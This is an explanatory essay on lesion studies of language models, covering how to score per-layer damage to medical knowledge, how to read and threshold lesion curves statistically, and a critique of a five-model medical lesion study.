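The share of formerly correct answers lost can rise even when accuracy stays the same. On 100 four-option questions, a model with an accuracy of 0.80 answers about 73 from knowledge, guesses about 7 correctly and gets 20 wrong. A lesion that removes no knowledge but changes the guesses will turn about 5 right answers wrong and about 5 wrong answers right. Accuracy stays at 0.80, but the model has lost 5 of its original 80 correct answers, or 6%. If the test includes only questions the intact model answered correctly, the share lost equals the fall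 in accuracy, and dividing it by 0.75 corrects for guessing.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the model gets worse. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, cite earlier work in which models kept their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 40% of their layers removed. Their predictions of ordinary text got worse in proportion to the number of layers removed. The log-probability of the right answer, r, can pick up this kind of gradual change:

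damage = log p(r) intact − log p(r) lesioned

If the probability of "metformin" falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the damage is log 2 = 0.69, even if metformin is still the most likely answer. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used this score to test its lesions on world history and global facts. The median damage was 0.89, so the right answer kept about 41% of its former probability.

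A fall in log-probability doesn't show where the probability went. The model may now favour a wrong drug, or it may be about to write "The usual choice is metformin". The logit difference helps here. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. For a right answer r and a wrong answer r′,

LD = logit(r) − logit(r′) = log p(r) − log p(r′)

and the damage is LD intact − LD lesioned. Suppose a lesion cuts the probability of "metformin" from 0.60 to 0.06 and that of "insulin" from 0.06 to 0.006. The log-probability score shows damage of 2.3, while the logit difference shows none, because the model still prefers metformin ten to one. The lesion has probably changed how the answer begins and left the fact alone.

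The wrong answer determines what the logit difference tests. Using an antibiotic tests only whether the model links metformin to diabetes, while using another diabetes drug tests whether the model can identify the one doctors usually try first. When drug names span several tokens, as many do, a researcher can add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each name, or use pairs of names that differ in their first token.

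Log-probability and logit difference come from the same run, so it makes sense to record both. If both show damage on the medical questions and neither does on the controls, that is much stronger evidence of lost medical knowledge than accuracy alone could provide.

### Gibberish and wrong facts

Short answers leave out much of what people want from a medical model, such as a full account of a drug's side effects. A judge model can compare long answers from the intact and lesioned models. Marinescu and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, with a scale from 1 (no degradation) to 10 (gibberish).

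A scale like this counts both gibberish and fluent wrong answers as damage and gives gibberish the higher score, although only fluent wrong answers suggest lost medical knowledge. Suppose that removing layer A turns six answers out of ten into gibberish, removing layer B turns six into fluent answers with wrong facts, and the other four are unharmed in each case. If gibberish scores 10, a fluent wrong answer 7 and an unharmed answer 1, the average is 6.4 for layer A and 4.6 for layer B. Layer A looks more important for medicine, even though all the evidence of lost medical knowledge comes from removing layer B.

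Scoring in two steps separates lost medical knowledge from a general loss of fluency. The judge first decides whether the answer is readable. It then compares the medical content of readable answers with a checklist written for each question, counting the expected symptoms and the wrong ones. The researcher reports the share of unreadable answers separately. If most answers are unreadable, the rest may come from the easiest questions, so the log-probability of a short answer is a better test of whether the model retains the fact.

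The intact model needs the same readability check, because otherwise a researcher could mistake loops it already produces for lesion damage. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, some intact models got stuck in loops when they always chose the most likely next token, and the researchers had to add a repetition penalty.

### How far judge models agree with experts

Judge models are less reliable in specialist fields than in general conversation. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to instructions in their own field, with 25 instructions per field. A judge model agreed with the experts' overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Choosing at random would give about 50%. *Same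 Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 and people agreed 85% of the time on general chatbot answers.

Newer results are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Where researchers had compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied substantially between tasks. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* tested five open models on 270 medical questions and found that raw agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 across safety criteria. Raw agreement can be misleading, because if 95% of answers are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time.

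Agreement also depends on what the judge is rating. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining several judges helped only a little. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

Li and colleagues report that LLM judges may favour longer answers and overvalue fluent but weak reasoning. Such a judge would be too lenient towards a long, confident answer that lists the wrong symptoms, which is the kind of error a medical lesion study needs to find. Judges may also prefer text from related models. If that preference is constant, it largely cancels out in comparisons between layers of one model, but not between different models. According to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German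 Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), it is also unclear whether judges can recognise when they have too little basis for a judgement and decline to give one.

A judge that works well on ordinary medical answers may still fail on damaged text. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, experts labelled 77 answers as machine failures, such as loops and stray symbols, rather than as something resembling human aphasia. A judge model's label matched theirs on only 23 of these, while a small classifier trained on examples matched on 51. The task was harder than separating readable from unreadable text, since most of the answers had one of five possible labels, and the researchers disturbed the models by adding a vector to the residual stream rather than removing parts. Still, the result is a good reason to have clinicians mark a sample of lesioned answers, covering mild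 and severe damage, before relying on a judge for the rest. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites evidence that criteria written for each question work better than general ones, which favours a checklist for lupus over a general instruction to rate quality.

### Scoring by type of error

A researcher can also record what kind of mistake the model makes. Fridriksson and colleagues did this to compare damaged language models with people who had aphasia after a stroke. They used picture naming, with data from 214 patients, and sentence completion, with data from 184, and sorted the wrong answers of patients and models into the same six types. For example, calling a sheep a "goat" is a semantic error, and calling it a "sheeb" is a phonemic one.

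The model had 13 billion parameters and handled images and text. The researchers added random noise to some of the weights in one layer at a time, rather than removing layers. They replaced each affected weight w with w(1 + ε), where ε is a random number with a mean of zero. They varied the layer, the share of weights affected and the size of the noise.

The comparison with patients had three steps:

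- From the patients' data, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts damage in 24 brain regions from the mix of errors a person makes.
- They fed each damaged model's mix of errors into this regression, which gave a predicted brain lesion.
- They compared the predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar, and with the average lesions of random groups of five.

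The similar patients matched the prediction better than the random baseline did in 67.1% of 1,987 conditions for picture naming and 68.3% of 2,228 for sentence completion. Both figures would be about 50% if the errors carried no information. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. These results exclude conditions in which the model made almost no errors, almost never responded or made nearly all its errors of one type.

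The result is weaker evidence about how language models are organised than the percentages might suggest. The regression had already been trained on these patients to link errors to brain damage, so any mix of errors within the human range, whatever produced it, should tend to give a predicted lesion like those of patients with similar errors. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the link they found between types of error and particular brain pathways may come from the patients' data and not from the model.

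Roll and colleagues compared the errors made by language models and people and found large differences. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' answers and 10.9% of the human ones, while difficulty finding words appeared in 0.3% of the models' answers and 22.2% of the human ones. The scores for individual symptoms also depended on which judge model did the scoring. These results support sorting errors by type, but they give little reason to expect that clinical categories will fit a damaged model.

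Both studies concern language rather than medical facts. Fridriksson and colleagues found that semantic errors peaked when they disturbed roughly layers 8–20 of 40, but errors such as calling a sheep a goat can't be used to locate where a model stores the side effects of metformin. A medical study would need its own error types, such as a related wrong fact, an unrelated wrong fact, an off-topic answer, a refusal and unreadable text. A lesioned model that names a different diabetes drug instead of metformin has lost the specific fact but kept the link between the disease and a group of drugs, while one that names an antibiotic has lost that link too.

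Refusals need their own category because a lesion can change whether a model answers or refuses. In the study by Roll and colleagues, one lesioned model switched from describing a scene to saying it could not fulfil the request. The reverse may happen with a question about the lethal dose of amlodipine, which an intact model may refuse and a lesioned one may answer. A score that only measures how much the answer changed would count either switch as damage, even if the model's knowledge had not changed.

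## Reading a per-layer lesion curve

The layers with the highest damage scores on a lesion curve may not be where medical knowledge sits, as the invented results below show for a model with eight layers. Each value in the first two rows is the share of previously correct answers that the model gets wrong without the given layer.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
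| Medical questions | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Control questions | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Specific damage | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Layers 0 and 7 make up the top quarter of the medical curve. Removing either one hurts performance on the control questions almost as much, so neither peak is evidence about medicine in particular. Specific damage is highest at layer 3, which ranks third on the medical curve.

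The medical curve in this example is high at the first layers, mostly low in the middle and higher again at the end. This shape is common, but other curves have one sharp peak, a broad plateau or no clear peak. Each shape has several possible explanations, only one of which is that the layers at the high points store medical facts.

### High at the first layers

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) introduced a name for early peaks in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x7B on six question sets covering reading comprehension, school science, physical common sense and ambiguous pronouns. They treated each layer's attention and MLP as separate units and ranked them by Shapley value, which measures how much a unit contributes on average when different groups of other units are missing. Then they removed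 the units one at a time, let the residual stream pass through unchanged, and measured accuracy.

Three early units stood out in each model, and Zhang and colleagues called them cornerstone layers. In Llama3-8B they were the attention and MLP of layer 0 and the MLP of layer 1. In Llama3-70B they were the attention and MLP of layer 0 and the MLP of layer 3. In Mixtral they were the attention and experts of layer 0 and the experts of a second early layer, which the paper gives as layer 1 in a table and layer 3 in the text. The table gives the average drop in performance from removing one unit.

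| Unit removed | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | Mixtral-8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cornerstone unit | 29.3% | 36.7% | 23.5% |
| One other unit | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

In the Llama models, losing one cornerstone unit often reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions can lose only 30 points before it reaches that level, so an average drop of about 30% can mean near-total failure. Mixtral's accuracy stayed above the guessing level on five of the six question sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing a few experts for each token keeps the model from relying too heavily on any one unit.

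They also hypothesized that cornerstone layers turn the starting vectors into a form that every later layer builds on. If so, removing layer 0 spoils an answer about lupus for the same reason it spoils one about a pronoun.

Later research offers a more specific explanation. In many transformers, attention goes mostly to one token, often the first, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sinks often occur with massive activations, a few extremely large numbers in a token's vector. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment on LLaMA3-8B that removed the first layer's MLP output at the beginning-of-text token. No sinks then formed at any depth.

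Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations persist across layers and act much like extra fixed parameters. A lesion that prevents them from forming therefore changes the conditions under which all later layers operate. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that moderately weakening the sinks improved results, while removing them completely made performance worse.

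Damage from losing the sink can appear at layers other than layer 0. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives an example of amplification at layer 7, and some models, including Qwen2 7B, develop massive activations in more than one stage. A researcher can test for this cause by skipping the suspect layer at every token except the opening marker. The marker's vector cannot depend on later tokens, so the massive activation still forms there. If the model still fails, the loss of the sink was not the main problem.

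### Raised at the end

The last layers prepare the vector that the model converts into scores for the next token, so removing one can spoil the wording of an answer the model has already worked out. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found that early and late layers were particularly important for keeping the text stable. Without layer 24, Mistral gave valid answers and then kept rambling. Measures of repetition rose sharply, but its test scores did not fall.

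A judge model that compares whole answers would probably count the rambling as damage, but a score based on the answer's first token would not. If a late peak appears under the judge but disappears when the researcher scores short answers, the layer probably matters for writing.

A late layer can also help select the fact. Suppose earlier layers have raised the scores of several diabetes drugs, and layer 7 in the example settles the choice in favour of metformin. Removing layer 7 would then lower the logit difference between metformin and the other diabetes drugs. But if the control curve rises by the same amount at that layer, as it does in the example, the layer probably helps select answers of every kind.

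### A peak on everything

A layer that matters for nearly every task can also lie in the middle of the stack, where it is easier to mistake for a store of facts. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed OLMo's 32 layers one at a time and tested the model after each removal on ten datasets, including mathematics, code, science and common sense. They measured the normalised damage described earlier, capped at 1 when the lesioned model does worse than guessing.

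Layers 8 and 16 were critical. Removing layer 16 alone cut accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets, and reduced it to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school-science questions. The results on mathematics and pronouns suggest that layer 16 is not specific to drugs, but a researcher who lesioned OLMo and tested it only on drug questions would probably find a tall peak there and might label it a drug layer.

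Other layers of the same model had much narrower effects. For example, removing layer 14 cut accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a mathematics dataset, but by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset. A layer that matters for almost everything can be two layers away from one that matters for a particular kind of task.

Hinostroza and colleagues also ran a pruning experiment that gives an idea of how far the curves for different subjects agree. They removed a quarter of LLaMA3-8B, choosing parts whose loss had little effect on a set of questions. The intact model averaged 70.0 on eight benchmarks. The pruned model averaged 65.0 when the questions were a mixture from all eight, and 63.2 when they came only from ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions. Much of what the model needs for easy science questions is therefore also needed for other tests.

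MMLU, the broad exam, was an exception. The intact model scored 65.1 on it, compared with 44.8 after pruning guided by ARC-Easy and 63.0 after pruning guided by MMLU's own questions. The exam evidently depends on some parts of the model that easy science questions don't need, possibly because of its subjects or the form of its questions. Medical exam questions could behave the same way, which is a reason to use control questions from other subjects in the same format.

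Specific damage removes peaks shared by the medical and control questions, but it can miss a medical effect where those peaks are tallest. At layer 0 in the example, the model loses 88% of the control answers, so specific damage could be no more than 0.12 even if the model lost every medical answer. The value of 0.02 therefore does not show that layer 0 has no special role in medicine. A gentler lesion, such as one that keeps half of the layer's contribution, would leave more room for a difference to appear.

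### One sharp peak

If a peak remains after the researcher subtracts the control damage, as at layer 3, they can reasonably suspect that the layer does something necessary for answering medical questions. It might write medical facts into the residual stream or move facts that earlier layers have written.

In Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's study of Mamba, a sharp peak came mainly from moving information between tokens. They gave a 48-layer model sentences about several people and tested whether it could name the right one. Removing layers one at a time identified layers 0 and 39 as important. They then blocked all the layers from passing information specific to the sentence between tokens, and restored them one by one until the model could do the task again. Every minimal set of restored layers they found included layer 39. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of these sets, so it usually worked on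 each token separately. Further tests indicated that layer 39 shifts information about each name one token forward and writes its result only at the last token. The lesion curve alone would not have shown this difference between the two layers.

A small change by one layer can also have large consequences when later layers amplify it, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. Many researchers estimate a layer's importance without removing it, by measuring how much it changes the direction of the residual stream. By this measure, layer 16 of OLMo looks unimportant. However, the measure correlated only weakly or moderately with the damage from removing the layer, with absolute coefficients of 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo.

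Hinostroza and colleagues also proved that the estimate can fail completely. For any set of distinct prompts, they can construct a transformer that answers every prompt correctly but drops to zero accuracy without the layer that changes the stream's direction least. The height of a peak is therefore a poor guide to how much information a layer adds.

The layer may also supply a non-medical skill that is needed to answer medical questions. Shrestha and colleagues found sharp drops on mathematics problems when they removed certain layers. To test whether garbled text caused the drops, they gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 short problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle lowered both accuracy and the probability of the right number, so the model had lost some ability to do arithmetic.

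Questions about drug doses often require arithmetic. To answer "How much should a 20 kg child receive at 15 mg per kg?", a model has to multiply. Removing a layer that does arithmetic would damage this answer but not answers about capital cities, so the layer would show high specific damage even though the model had lost no medical knowledge. A better control is a question about the price of apples that requires the same multiplication.

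### A broad plateau

When many neighbouring layers show similar damage, forming a plateau in the curve, each may hold part of the knowledge, or the answer may require a long series of steps. The scoring method can also produce a plateau, as Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the same exam, MMLU, in three ways. Two methods compared the probabilities of the possible answers, and these showed damage mainly when the earliest layers were removed. The third had the models write out an answer, and with it, removing middle and deeper layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

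Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. But they scored their common-sense and retrieval tests by probability and their main reasoning test, GSM8K, by written answers. Their MMLU results show that the scoring method alone can change which layers look important. Comparing the common-sense test with MathQA, a mathematics test, avoids this problem because both were scored by probability. Lesioning the middle layers still lowered accuracy on MathQA but had a negligible effect on the common-sense test. The effect on MathQA was small, though, at most a 0.06 drop in accuracy. Their conclusion may be partly right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the contrast between the curves suggests.

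They also gave LLaMA-3.1-8B science questions with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. The evidence reduced the damage from lesions, most of all in the middle and deeper layers. A medical researcher could try the same comparison with a paragraph from a textbook. If the plateau shrinks, some of it probably came from failures of recall. But the paragraph also makes the questions easier, and a model can answer easier questions correctly after more damage of any kind.

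Averaging over questions can also produce a low, broad plateau. Suppose the model needs layer 10 for lupus, layer 14 for gout, layer 18 for asthma, and other layers in that range for other diseases. The average curve would be low and broad even though each fact depends on a single layer. A researcher can check for this by recording which lesions make the model answer each question incorrectly. If the model fails most questions for only one or two of the lesions, and these differ from disease to disease, the individual facts are more localised than the average curve suggests.

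### Flat curves and negative damage

A curve that stays near zero may mean that no single layer is essential for these questions, perhaps because other layers can supply the same information or compensate when one is lesioned. It may also mean that the questions are too easy or the score is too coarse to show the damage.

In a large model, most of the curve will probably look flat unless the test set is unusually large. When Zhang and colleagues removed a unit other than a cornerstone from Llama3-70B, performance fell by 0.9% on average, or about one answer in a hundred. A test with 100 questions is too small to reliably distinguish an effect of this size from zero. Removing a whole layer may have a larger effect, since they removed only the attention or the MLP.

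A curve that is flat and high usually points to a problem with the lesion. For example, the code may erase the whole residual stream instead of only the layer's contribution. Running the lesion code with the layer's contribution left in place should give exactly the intact model's answers.

Damage can also be negative, meaning that the model scores better without a layer. Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, report that dropping one layer raised LLaMA 3.1 8B from 39% to 59% on a hard set of mathematics word problems. They chose the layer whose removal helped most, so some of the gain could be luck. But if no layer had any real effect, picking the best of 32 using 500 questions, the smallest validation set they describe, would add at most about 5 points by chance, which leaves most of the 20-point gain unexplained.

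Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing layer 23 from Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct and lowered it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca. Naim and colleagues suggest that some layers add noise on a particular task. A lesion could also raise a score by changing how the model formats its answers, so that the grading program recognises more of them.

Specific damage can be misleadingly positive when damage on the control questions is negative. If a lesion leaves medical accuracy unchanged and raises control accuracy by 0.10, the specific damage is 0 − (−0.10) = 0.10. Researchers should therefore publish the medical and control curves as well as the difference between them.

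### How many questions a peak needs

Even with well-matched controls, some layers will show specific damage by chance. If a lesion loses a share p of the medical answers and a share q of the control answers, with n questions in each set, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

For layer 3 in the example, p = 0.35 and q = 0.10. With 100 questions per set, SE = √(0.002275 + 0.0009) = 0.056, so the specific damage of 0.25 is about 4.4 standard errors above zero. With 10 questions per set, SE is about 0.18, and the same damage is only 1.4 standard errors above zero. With a single prompt per concept, the researcher cannot estimate this error.

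A common rule is to take a difference seriously if it exceeds two standard errors, which happens by chance about one time in twenty. This rule is too lenient for a whole curve. If eight layers have no real specific damage and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them exceeds two standard errors is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. For 80 layers it is 98%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of layers. With eight layers, the threshold becomes about 2.7 standard errors. Layer 3's specific damage must therefore exceed about 0.15 with 100 questions per set, which it easily does, and about 0.48 with 10, which it does not. Around 38 questions per set would be just enough for layer 3 to pass. For a model with 80 layers, the threshold is about 3.4 standard errors.

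Detecting smaller effects takes many more questions. If a lesion makes the model lose 20% of the medical answers and 10% of the control answers, passing the threshold for eight layers takes about 190 questions per set, and passing the threshold for 80 layers takes about 290. Even then, an effect of this size would pass only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true value as above it.

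### Smoothing

Researchers often smooth a lesion curve before looking for peaks. Marinescu and colleagues used Gaussian smoothing with a width (σ) of one layer, which replaces each layer's value with a weighted average of that value and those of nearby layers. The layer itself has a weight of 0.40, each immediate neighbour 0.24, each layer two places away 0.05, and more distant layers almost zero.

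If the errors at different layers are independent, this smoothing roughly halves the noise. A real effect that spans many neighbouring layers keeps almost all of its height, so it becomes easier to see. But a peak confined to one layer shrinks to 40% of its height, a larger reduction than in the noise, so it becomes harder to detect.

Smoothing the specific damage in the example lowers the value at layer 3 from 0.25 to 0.11 and raises the values at layers 2 and 4 to about 0.07. (The smoothing mirrors the curve at its ends, where layers lack neighbours on one side.) Someone who saw only the smoothed curve would think three layers were involved.

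Smoothing the medical curve itself has a worse effect. The value at layer 0 is so high that smoothing raises layer 1 to 0.43, and the top quarter changes from layers 0 and 7 to layers 0 and 1. Layer 3, the only one with much specific damage, falls from third place to fifth. It is better to subtract the control damage before smoothing, and to show the unsmoothed values too.

### Percentile thresholds

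After smoothing the curve, Marinescu and colleagues kept the layers with values above its 75th percentile. They kept up to three intervals, each at least two layers long. They used the same rule for lesions, activation patching and a gradient-based measure.

About a quarter of the values on any curve lie above its 75th percentile, even if the curve is noise, so this threshold selects 20 layers in an 80-layer model. Requiring intervals of two or more layers offers only limited protection, because smoothing of this width gives values at adjacent layers a correlation of 0.78 even when the original values were independent. The 20 highest values therefore tend to fall in runs, and a chart of them looks as if the model keeps its medical knowledge in a few bands of layers.

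The rule can also mark about as many layers in a model that loses almost no answers under any lesion as in one that breaks under every lesion. The width of the bands is therefore weak evidence of whether medical knowledge is localised or distributed. In the example, the rule marks layers 0 and 1 when applied to the smoothed medical curve, but layers 2 and 3 when applied to the smoothed specific damage, because smoothing has spread damage to layer 2 from its neighbour.

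A percentile can still help a researcher decide which layers to examine next, for instance when they can run a slower test on only 20 of them, but it cannot show that any of those layers has a real effect.

### Thresholds from controls and shuffled labels

A better threshold comes from asking how large the specific damage would be if the difference between medical and control questions made no difference to the lesion. Shuffling the labels gives a direct estimate:

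1. Record whether the model loses each of the 200 answers under each lesion.
2. Randomly relabel 100 of the questions as medical and the other 100 as controls. If the questions come in matched pairs, swap the labels at random within each pair.
3. Recalculate the specific damage at every layer and note the largest difference in either direction.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and use the value that only 5% of the largest differences exceed.

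In the example, this threshold would be about 0.16, so only layer 3 passes. Taking the largest difference across the whole curve corrects for the number of layers. It also accounts for lesions of neighbouring layers, which may damage the same questions. If the researcher smooths the real curve, the shuffled curves need the same smoothing. If a question appears in several wordings, they should all keep the same label because they test one fact.

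Unlike a percentile cutoff, this threshold can exclude every layer, which is the right result when the curve is only noise.

Control questions on several other subjects can provide a stricter threshold, because they show whether medicine differs from those subjects more than they differ from one another. A researcher might test law, geography, history and sport as well as medicine, and calculate each subject's damage minus the average damage on the others. If geography reaches 0.20 at some layer and law reaches 0.18, a medical peak of 0.19 is not unusual, even if it passes the shuffling test. Any two sets of questions differ in vocabulary, sentence length and difficulty, and with enough questions even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

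### Double dissociation

Suppose that removing layer 12 makes a model lose 40% of its correct answers about drugs and 10% of those about symptoms. The layer may be specialised for drugs, or the drug answers may be easier to disrupt by removing any layer. If removing layer 30 reverses these percentages, the drug answers cannot be easier to disrupt in general. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as much stronger evidence of separate functions than a single lesion.

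An 80-layer model has 3,160 possible pairs of layers, so a researcher who looks through the curves for a striking pair will often find one by chance. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the pair using one set of questions and test it on another.

A double dissociation that passes this test shows that the two kinds of question depend on the two layers to different degrees, but not that one layer is for drugs and the other for symptoms. In the games chip that Jonas and Kording lesioned, 385 of the 3,510 transistors (about 11%) were needed for one or two of the three games but not all three. A transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* and another needed only for *Space Invaders* form a perfect double dissociation, although neither has anything to do with the content of a game.

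Jonas and Kording add that the results would be unlikely to carry over to other games. They suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed only one kind of operation, such as the same calculation at every step. A game mixes many operations, and two games differ in many of them at once.

Lesioning can correctly identify what a component does when the function being tested corresponds to an actual component. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about brain research, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and picks out the few with faulty video. All of these have damaged video cards, and the video card does produce the video. But the parable then raises the question of whether knowing which parts are necessary amounts to understanding how the computer works.

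A language model may not have separate parts for "drugs" and "symptoms", even if layer 12 matters more for drug questions and layer 30 for symptom questions. If the drug questions have one-word answers and the symptom questions ask for lists, layer 30 could be needed for writing lists. A researcher can reduce this risk by making the questions differ as little as possible, such as "Name one drug for lupus" and "Name one symptom of lupus". The researcher can then change the form of both, for example by asking which disease a given drug treats and which disease a given symptom suggests. If the same difference between the layers remains, wording and answer format are much less likely to explain it.

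## What a lesion study of five models found

The lupus experiment is part of a larger study that Marinescu and colleagues posted in October 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used lesioning and three other methods to map where five language models store their knowledge of ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. Removing a single layer severely degraded the answers of Gemma3-27B and MedGemma-27B, while Llama3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B were the most robust. The study reports no control questions, so it is hard to tell whether the damage was specific to medical knowledge.

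### Five models and four methods

The five models come from four families: Meta's Llama3.3-70B (80 layers), Alibaba's Qwen-32B (64 layers), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (36 layers), and Google's Gemma3-27B and MedGemma-27B (62 layers each). MedGemma-27B is a version of Gemma 3 that Google trained further on medical data.

Marinescu and colleagues applied the identity lesion to one layer at a time and used GPT-4o to score the damage to each answer from 1 to 10.

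The second method, saliency, uses gradients to measure how strongly the model's score for an expected answer would respond to tiny changes in a layer's weights. The third is activation patching between two prompts with different right answers. The fourth is UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which plots the vectors at each layer on a plane, keeping similar vectors close together where possible.

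The table lists what the researchers asked, or which sentence they gave the model, for each concept.

| Concept | Lesion | Saliency | Activation patching | UMAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | "How long do people live around the world?" | The age at which someone is legally an adult | The likely cause of memory problems at age 75 or age 5 | "He is 20 years old." |
| Symptoms | "A patient has a lupus. What symptoms are associated with this disease?" | The main symptom of pneumonia | A common symptom of migraine or of epilepsy | "A patient has headache." |
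| Diseases | The likely diagnosis for a woman of 30 with chronic cough, shortness of breath and wheezing | The likely diagnosis for fever, productive cough and chest crackles | The likely diagnosis for chest pain with breathlessness or with coughing | "A patient was diagnosed with COPD." (a lung disease) |
| Drugs | "A patient takes Metformin. What are the side effects?" | A drug for high LDL cholesterol and diseased arteries | A common medication for ADHD or for depression | "A patient takes Atorvastatin." |
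| Doses | "What is a safe dose of Amlodipine and what is a lethal dose?" | Whether a patient who took 5 mg of amlodipine will be alive or dead | Whether a patient will be stable or dead after 5 mg or 100 mg of amlodipine | "A patient took 5mg of Amlodipine." |

For the other three methods, the researchers varied the ages, diseases, drugs or doses in most of the prompts. Their list marks no such variables in the lesion prompts, so each concept seems to have had one fixed question. The five models have 304 layers in total. If the researchers collected one answer to each question per lesion, the whole lesion experiment would come to 1,520 comparisons, and each point on a model's lesion curve for drugs would depend on a single answer about metformin.

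If the model picks its words partly at random, even two answers from the intact model to the same question would differ. Having the judge score one of these answers against the other would show how much of the score comes from this variation. If the second intact answer scores 3, a lesion that also scores 3 has done no measurable damage.

### Why some models were more robust

Llama3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B were robust to the removal of both early and late layers. Greater depth doesn't explain GPT-OSS-120B's robustness, because it has the fewest layers of the five models. Each lesion removes 2.8% of its layers, compared with 1.6% for the Gemma models, yet it did better than they did.

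The two most robust models also have the most parameters. Size may matter, although GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only a small fraction of its parameters for any one token. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts make a model less dependent on any one part. GPT-OSS-120B fits that suggestion, but Llama3.3-70B was also robust and has no experts. Five models from four families are too few to separate these explanations, since the models differ in size, design and training.

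Llama3.3-70B was the most robust of the five models to early lesions. This can be consistent with the cornerstone layers that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B, an earlier model of the same size. Llama3.3-70B could still fail badly without layer 0 and be more robust than the other models, as long as most of its other early layers are dispensable.

The ranking of the models may also depend on the judge's score, because Song and colleagues found that the scoring method can change which layers look important. Marinescu and colleagues plot the lesion scores layer by layer but leave them out of their tables, which report how well vectors predict age, how well they form clusters, and how patching affects doses. Readers therefore can't tell from the tables whether a model's answers became unreadable or only less accurate.

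### What Gemma and MedGemma have in common

Gemma3-27B and MedGemma-27B are the most useful pair in the study because they share an architecture and differ mainly in MedGemma's extra medical training. Lesions severely degraded both models. If the lesions had mostly removed medical knowledge, the extra training might have made MedGemma's damage different, for instance because the same facts were stored in more places.

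The two models' internal vectors are also very similar. Marinescu and colleagues measured clustering with the silhouette score. For one item it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to items in its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, a score near 0 means that they overlap, and a negative score means that items tend to lie closer to another group than to their own. Averaged over all layers, the score for symptoms was −0.28 in Gemma and −0.30 in MedGemma. For diseases it was −0.21 and −0.22. Symptoms clustered best at layer 12 in both models, and diseases at layer 61 in both.

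The similarity suggests that the lesions damaged general machinery that MedGemma inherited from Gemma. But medical training could also have strengthened medical knowledge in the layers that already held it. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) makes this second explanation plausible. Its experiments removed layers from four variants each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, including the original pre-trained models, and tested them on mathematics. The layers that mattered for mathematics stayed the same after further training. So two versions of a model can have similar lesion curves even when the damage is specific to a subject.

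Control questions would help decide between these explanations. The similarity between the two models is not enough on its own, because the total damage on medical questions can be the same under either explanation.

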